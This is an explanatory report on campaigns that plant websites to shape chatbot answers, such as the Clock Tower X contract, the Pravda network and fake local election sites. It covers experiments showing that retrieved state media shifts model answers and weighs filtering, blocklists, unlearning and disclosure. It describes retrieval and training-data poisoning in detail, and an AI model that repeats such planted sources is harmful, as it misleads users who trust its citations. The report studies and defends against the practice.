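TigerWeb's intentions are uncertain, but a contract states the aim of Clock Tower X, an American firm run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. Israel hired Parscale in September 2025, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). Responsible Statecraft reported that the contract, then worth $6 million, called for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* later put the contract's value at $46.5 million and reported that Havas, the intermediary in the Hanover case, had awarded it.

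Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" with chatbots but declined to provide data, according to the Quincy Institute (2026). Most of the sites have only a few hundred visitors a month. They also disclose who pays for them, in a notice that Clock Tower X distributes the material for the State of Israel.

Journalists who tested chatbots got different results:

- Axios tested ChatGPT, which did not cite the sites, according to a summary of its article by the news service AllMind.
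- Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* reports that its prompts could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them.
- Drop Site News asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes", and its top source was Allyvia.org, one of Parscale's sites. Microsoft Copilot also cited the network.

These results are compatible because each chatbot searches for and chooses pages differently. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Copilot also cited Pravda far more often than the other three chatbots did, although Copilot may have changed a great deal since.

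A single citation proves that a chatbot can cite a site, but a few failed attempts don't rule it out. Even if 30 varied questions produced no citations, the true rate could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. Drop Site's question also counts against the view that chatbots cite such sites only in data voids, since American military support for Israel is heavily covered. However, few pages may match the exact question, so a void could still exist for that wording.

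None of these tests measures the framing promised in the contract. Perplexity might have answered "Yes" without Allyvia.org. An investigator would have to compare Perplexity's answers with and without the site among the retrieved pages, and look for changes in which arguments come first and which facts are missing.

### Changing the retrieved pages

Li and colleagues ran this kind of comparison with their collection of state media articles. They asked four models 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. The questions about each territory were in English and the languages of the countries that claimed it, so those about Crimea were in English, Russian and Ukrainian. Each model answered with no retrieved documents, with Wikipedia articles, and with state media articles.

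The researchers also varied which state media a model could retrieve. In one version, it received articles only from the country whose language the question used, so a question in Russian retrieved only articles from Russian outlets. In the other, it could retrieve articles from all the countries that claimed the territory.

They then measured how much a model's answers favoured different countries in different languages. If a model agrees with Wikipedia 80% of the time in the language of the country that controls a territory, and 40% of the time in the other claimants' languages, the gap is 40 points, or 100% of the smaller figure. When models could retrieve only one country's English-language state media, the gap exceeded 100% for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. Articles in the country's own language had a smaller effect. The English articles may be more one-sided because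 governments write them for foreigners, or English text may influence the models more. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Pooling articles from all the claimants made every model more consistent across languages, but not more accurate. Wikipedia articles improved agreement with Wikipedia in seven of eight combinations of model and setting. State media articles reduced agreement in eight of 16 combinations, improved it in two, and made little difference in six. The comparison is somewhat unfair to state media because answers were scored against Wikipedia.

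The experiment gives causal evidence that retrieved text can change an answer, which the chatbot audits can't provide. But the effect in a real chatbot is probably smaller, since a search engine normally returns other sources alongside state media. The version with only one country's outlets is closest to what happens when someone asks a question in a language where one government dominates the web. The models tested are also old (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R 35B), and Li and colleagues leave tests of newer ones to later work.

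To adapt the design to a synthetic organization, an investigator could give a model ten retrieved pages, including one from the organization, and then replace that page with a real outlet's page on the same subject. Repeating this over many questions would show how much that one page changes the answers.

### What real users ask

Google told NPR that the questions in its experiment were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. Alyukov and colleagues similarly say that a chatbot can mislead someone in this way only if the person asks a very specific question on a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards then fail.

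Neither a 5% nor a 33% failure rate shows how many people receive false answers, which also depends on how often they ask such questions:

misleading answers = questions asked × share on affected topics × failure rate on those topics

Uncertainty about how often people ask about affected topics can matter much more than the disagreement between the two audits. Suppose people ask a chatbot 100 million questions. If one in 100,000 concerns an affected topic, the chatbot gives 50 misleading answers at a 5% failure rate and 330 at a 33% rate. If one in 1,000 does, the totals are 5,000 and 33,000.

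AI companies have the records needed to estimate that share, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies release aggregated data on how people use chatbots. Outside researchers can get some genuine questions, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese politics, but prompts on one subject don't show how common that subject is overall.

A question that is rare overall may be common among the people most at risk. Hardly anyone would ask whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories in Armenia unless they had already seen the claim, perhaps in a post from a friend. Someone who has seen it may ask a chatbot whether it is true, and a citation to a Pravda site could then look like independent confirmation. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would need to know what people had read before they asked, which a chatbot's records often don't include.

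## Removing or discounting the contaminated text

Companies can remove a synthetic organization's text or discount it, which means keeping it but giving it less weight. They can do either before training, after training, or when a chatbot fetches pages to answer a question.

| When | Who can act | How fast | Main cost | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Whoever builds the corpus | In time for the next model only | Little for a list of domains, a great deal for reading every page | Losing honest pages, keeping unlisted sites |
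| After training | The developer, or anyone who adapts an open model | Probably days to weeks | Further training and testing | Hiding a claim without removing it, damaging related answers |
| At retrieval | Search engines and chatbot companies | The same day | Little per domain, but the work never ends | Hiding real publishers, missing new addresses |

Because training and retrieval are separate routes, a company usually needs to act at more than one point.

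### How TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian text

TildeOpen is a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. Its developers said they filtered its training data because Russian state-controlled media pollute the public web with propaganda, and the falsehoods then reach AI systems. They first removed sites on lists of banned domains, including sites that Latvia's National Electronic Mass Media Council had restricted.

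When they examined what was left, they still found Russian text with strong anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian content. They then used Latent Dirichlet Allocation, which groups documents by words that tend to occur together, to sort the Russian data into 200 clusters. They deleted every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects.

The filtering removed about 5% of Russian documents. The model's Russian data came to 77.5 billion tokens, so if the deleted documents were of average length, they held roughly 4 billion tokens, more than the model's entire Macedonian dataset (3.6 billion).

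A topic filter can't distinguish propaganda from reporting that contradicts it, because the two use similar vocabulary. An exiled Russian newspaper's investigation of a massacre uses much the same words as a state outlet's denial. Suppose 1,000 accurate and 250 false documents describe an event, and the filter removes 90% of each. That leaves 100 accurate and 25 false documents, so the false share is still 20%. If the filter removes only 80% of the false documents, 50 remain, and the false share rises to 33%.

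It is unclear whether the filtering changed the model's output about Russia or Ukraine. *TildeOpen LLM* evaluates the base model with five benchmarks of grammar, reading comprehension, reasoning and general knowledge, which can't detect such a change. A proper test would put the same questions about the war to two models, one trained with the filter and one without.

Another of the developers' rules may have removed Pravda without anyone having to identify it. They dropped "sources with more than four subdomains" because these are often spam. If the rule counts how many subdomains a site has, it would remove the Pravda domain, which hosts most of the network's portals, but also any legitimate blogging platform that gives each writer a subdomain.

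### Testing a blocklist against content-level filters

In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) compared a blocklist of domains with models that read each page. They turned 20 common narratives from Russian state media into yes-or-no questions, such as whether sanctions against Russia mainly harm the European Union. In January 2024 they ran related searches in nine languages on Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo. Human coders read 2,183 of the resulting pages in English translation and judged that 388 (18%) supported the relevant narrative.

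The blocklist combined four public lists of propaganda sites and flagged every page on a listed domain. The best content-level filter was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which read each page in its original language.

Two rates describe such a filter. Precision is the share of flagged pages that really support the narrative, and recall is the share of supporting pages that the filter flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

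F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall than an ordinary average would be. A filter that flags every page has perfect recall, but if only 18% of pages are supportive, its precision is 0.18 and its F1 is about 0.31.

GPT-5.4 had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.70, giving an F1 of about 0.73. At that recall, it found about 272 of the 388 pages that supported the narrative and missed about 116. At that precision, it flagged about 358 pages in total, including about 86 that did not support the narrative.

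| Filter | Supporting pages found | Supporting pages missed | Other pages flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 137 | 251 | about 180 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | about 272 | about 116 | about 86 | 0.73 |

The blocklist did especially badly on research institutes, finding only about one of their 30 supporting pages. Its recall also depended heavily on language, at 69% in Russian but 4% in German.

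Some of the models' errors reflect uncertainty about the labels. Two coders disagreed on 16% of the pages they both read, and a third decided those cases. The two disagreed less often about whether a page said that Ukraine's army has a Nazi ideology (5%) than about whether it said that Western media censor important information (24%). The third coder usually decided that the page did not support the narrative. The smaller models made the same mistake as the coders, treating pages that discussed a narrative as if they endorsed it.

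The F1 of 0.73 would be lower on a training corpus, where supporting pages are rarer. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 86 of the 1,795 non-supporting pages, or 4.8%. In a corpus of a million pages, 10,000 of them supporting, GPT-5.4 would at the same rates find 7,000 of the supporting pages and wrongly remove about 47,000 others. Precision would fall to 13% and F1 to 0.22. The real figures might be better, because the wrongly flagged pages in the test came from searches on these subjects, and pages on unrelated subjects, such as gardening, are easier to classify.

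Reading every page with a large model also takes a lot of computation. Each model received up to 12,000 characters per page, or about 3,000 tokens of English. At that length, the 9.7 billion documents left in Olmo 3's web data after deduplication could require processing 29 trillion tokens. TildeOpen's entire training run used 2 trillion. A developer would more likely run a simple topic filter first and use the large model only on the pages it selects. Smaller classifiers trained on the coders' labels need less computation, but their F1 scores were only about 0.5.

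### Removing a publisher or removing a message

A developer should not delete every page that the blocklist missed. Of those 251 pages, 173 were on the sites of mainstream news organizations, governments, international bodies or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions were hurting Europe instead of Russia. Russian state media make the same argument, but *taz* is a real newspaper, and its writers may sincerely believe it.

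Tonneau and colleagues measured whether text supports a narrative, not whether its publisher has a false identity. A blocklist of an operator's known domains would remove nearly all the pages the operator publishes there, even if most of the text carrying its message stayed in the corpus. But a content-level filter could let through most of the Burke Institute's site, because the articles copied from real scholars don't necessarily support any Russian narrative.

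Developers who object to a fabricated identity should therefore use a blocklist based on investigations like those in the earlier sections. Those who want a model to repeat a particular false claim less often need to examine content, including content from real publishers, which requires many more judgments about whether a claim is false or merely unpopular.

Blocklists also tend to come late. OpenAI exposed the Burke Institute about 18 months after its operators registered the web address, and until then developers had no published finding to act on.

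Discounting does less damage than removal when the evidence is uncertain. Olmo 3's developers repeated their best web pages up to seven times, and a developer doing the same could keep a doubtful site's pages without repeating them. If investigators show that 37 sites share an operator, a developer could also cap their combined text at the amount it would accept from one site.

### Does removal after training require starting again?

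DFRLab claims that only full retraining removes learned text. This is right if "remove" means producing the model that would have existed without the text. Training even TildeOpen, which is small by commercial standards, took about 1.5 million GPU-hours on 768 processors, or roughly 80 days of continuous computation. Few developers would repeat that to remove a few thousand pages.

Developers save copies of a model during training, but restarting from the last copy made before the first contaminated page usually saves almost no training, because the data is usually shuffled. If 2,200 contaminated pages are scattered at random, the first one appears on average 0.05% of the way through training. Restarting from a saved copy would help only if the pages were in a batch of data added late in training.

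Most users care more about what the model says than about whether its weights match those of an uncontaminated model. Graf and colleagues planted a preference in their largest model, and ordinary post-training reduced it from 19.0 points to 2.6 without targeting it. Adding examples that correct a specific false claim may work better. But anyone who builds on a released base model starts with the full preference.

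Unlearning is a more direct approach. The developer trains the model further, with the aim of making the unwanted text less probable while preserving everything else. A simple version minimizes

loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget

where the loss is the model's prediction error and λ sets how strongly to push the unwanted text out. If λ is too small, little changes. If it is too large, the model also gets worse at related subjects or at writing in general.

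It is hard to tell whether unlearning has removed a claim or only stopped the model from stating it. One test is to retrain the model briefly on a few of the facts it was meant to unlearn and check whether it starts stating the others again. If it does, the information was still in the weights. Unlearning methods have often failed such tests, so the absence of a claim from a model's answers doesn't prove that the claim has been removed.

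Synthetic organizations add another difficulty, because the developer has to choose which text the model should forget. If the developer chooses the Burke Institute's pages, the model may unlearn real scholarship. If it chooses Pravda's copy of an RT article, the original and other copies may remain among the texts to keep, so one part of the formula trains the model to forget what the other part trains it to retain. The developer would do better to target specific false claims and bylines than whole pages. It should then test the model with the four kinds of questions described earlier, along with questions about true events that resemble the false ones.

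### Google, OpenAI and the election sites

Google and OpenAI responded differently to the 37 sites promoting mostly Democratic candidates. VisionHeight found in early October that at least one of them was on Google's first page of results, above the election reference site Ballotpedia. Google said it had detected a policy violation "in this instance" and taken "swift action", according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). That doesn't establish that Google blocked all 37 sites, but none of them appeared on the first page or in the AI summaries when NPR tested Google search on 22 and 23 October.

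OpenAI's spokesperson said that ChatGPT's search tools "cite from a range of sources" so that people can judge for themselves, and that the company acts on problems brought to its attention. After this reply, NPR asked one question five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon every time. In some of those answers, it still described Sean McCann as having the most detailed affordability plan. Given five citations in five attempts, the true citation rate for that question was probably above about 55%, so any change OpenAI had made by then had not stopped ChatGPT from citing the site.

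A range of sources helps readers only if they can tell the sources apart. ChatGPT often cited the network alongside Ballotpedia or a candidate's own site, which readers can recognize. A reader who sees the Kalamazoo Beacon beside them has no reason to suspect that it exists to promote one candidate. OpenAI could keep its policy and still label the Beacon as one of 37 sites with the same unknown operator. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who studies influence campaigns, told NPR that the operator should have disclosed its funding or at least "that this is a linked effort".

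OpenAI's election preparations did not cover this weakness. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, reports that the company arranged to get voting procedures from the nonprofit Democracy Works and election results from the Associated Press. Neither arrangement supplies the positions of candidates for Congress or a city council, which the network's sites offered.

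Removing a site from Google may also remove it from ChatGPT, but not reliably. For a blog post, GSQi's *When “Mt. AI” crumbles, ChatGPT can follow [Case Study]*, a search consultant checked ChatGPT citations after Google penalized a section of AI-generated local news. Most had disappeared, but one remained, perhaps because ChatGPT had found the page through Bing. These are one person's spot checks, but like the Kalamazoo Beacon case, they show that each company has to check its own results.

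Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Google says this only clarifies existing rules. A rule about manipulation is easier to apply fairly than one about truth, because reviewers can look for evidence such as mass registration and invented newsrooms without judging a site's politics. But some signs of manipulation, such as allowing AI crawlers and writing in a question-and-answer format, may also appear on honest sites that want readers.

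### What disclosure rules reveal

Disclosure lets other people decide whether to remove or discount a source. Filings under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, such as those for the Hanover Institute, document ties between sites and governments. Developers could use these filings to label a site at retrieval instead of blocking it. In training, a disclosure can get lost if, for example, an extraction program strips footers and keeps a Hanover report without its notice.

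The European Union requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, following the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that developers must list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

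Common Crawl's November 2025 release contains about 37 million domains. A developer that scraped that many would have to list 3.7 million of them. Pravda's English pages alone probably put its domain among the largest million in that crawl, so it should appear on such a list. The Kalamazoo Beacon, which has 16 stories, probably would not appear. A list of only 1,000 domains would leave out almost every synthetic organization.

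The ranking depends on how much content the developer collected, according to PYMNTS, so later filtering may have removed all of a listed domain's pages. A listing is therefore better evidence that a domain was crawled than that a model was trained on it. The Commission's notice makes only a recommendation for domains below the cutoff.

In *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that it was unclear whether developers should take the top 10% of sites for each type of content or across all types combined. Because video files are so large, a few video sites could outrank thousands of news sites in a combined ranking by file size.

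Under the AI Act's original timetable, the duty covered new models from August 2025, and the Commission could enforce it from August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027, so in late 2026 an investigator may find no summary for a model released before the rule took effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a summary must also name the crawlers, the period of collection and all large public datasets. These details can be as useful as the domain list, because an investigator can use them for the date checks and corpus searches described earlier.

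Brandt proposes that AI companies publish regular threat reports, as social media companies already do. AI companies can see activity that outsiders can't, such as the prompts behind the Burke Institute's posts. Their reports can also help other companies act. For example, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after OpenAI shared its findings. For filtering, the most useful part of such a report would be a dated list of domains with the evidence for each.

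Threat reports are also limited, because a company sees only operators who use its products and may hesitate to publish cases that embarrass it. A fixed publication schedule would at least make long gaps between reports noticeable.

### Who decides which institutions are genuine

Any blocklist lets somebody decide which institutions count as genuine. TildeOpen's developers relied partly on Latvia's national media regulator, which has legal authority but also reflects its government's view of its enemies. In 2022 the regulator revoked the licence of TV Rain, an independent Russian channel in exile. A regulator that acts against Russian state media can therefore also act against the Kremlin's critics, though this doesn't show that the developers' lists included TV Rain.

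Bernard notes that AI companies are defending themselves against accusations that they are biased against conservatives. Those critics may be angry if a company blocks a pro-Republican network but pleased if it blocks a pro-Democratic one on identical evidence. Governments and parties could also press for the removal of a think tank they dislike by calling it fake.

A filter for propaganda can easily remove ordinary opinions too, as some of the narratives in the SWARM test show. The test includes questions on whether the United States strives for global dominance and whether European foreign policy has double standards. Many people with no connection to Russia would answer yes to both.

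Search engines already rank sites and developers already discard most of the web, so refusing to decide doesn't solve the problem. Quality filters remove far more honest text than a list of fabricated institutes would. A company can limit its judgments to questions it can check. It could block organizations graded *fabricated*, label those graded *covertly directed*, and leave disclosed advocacy alone. It should publish its evidence, let organizations appeal, and apply the same standard to both political parties and to friendly governments.

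### Small publishers and small languages

Small and dissident publishers often resemble synthetic organizations. They may have a new domain, few incoming links, no public address and writers who stay anonymous because they fear arrest. An automatic rule based on these features would remove or discount much of their text, while a well-funded operator could get past it by paying for a registered company and a real office.

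People can also misuse removal procedures to suppress journalism. A Michigan reporter's article about a congressional candidate's ties to a data centre disappeared from Google after a false copyright claim, according to WBUR's *Articles about Republican running for Congress in Florida disappeared from Google. Why?* (2026). Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Censorship whac-a-mole* describes how one of the foundation's articles, about an executive's efforts to silence a journalist, disappeared from Google search. If companies accepted anonymous reports of fake institutes, the people running those institutes could file false reports against the journalists investigating them.

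The foundation could discover the problem by searching for its exact headline. A publisher dropped from a training corpus cannot run a similar test unless the corpus is public, so mistakes in training filters can last longer than mistakes in search. Developers should therefore publish their domain blocklists, or at least let publishers ask whether they are listed.

Filtering errors do more harm in small languages because there is less text to replace what a filter removes. TildeOpen's developers had only about 10 million distinct tokens of Latgalian, a language of eastern Latvia, and repeated them 2.34 times on average. A page that a filter wrongly removes would therefore have been used more than twice in training, but a propaganda page that the filter misses is also repeated. The same applies to Serbian, which they repeated 2.17 times.

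Developers also can't easily measure these errors. Even in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, SWARM has only 17 pages that support a narrative, too few for a reliable score. The dataset has no pages in Latgalian, Serbian or Belarusian. Before running an automatic filter on a small language, a developer could ask speakers to read a few hundred of the pages the filter would delete. If many are legitimate, blocking a short list of investigated domains would be safer.
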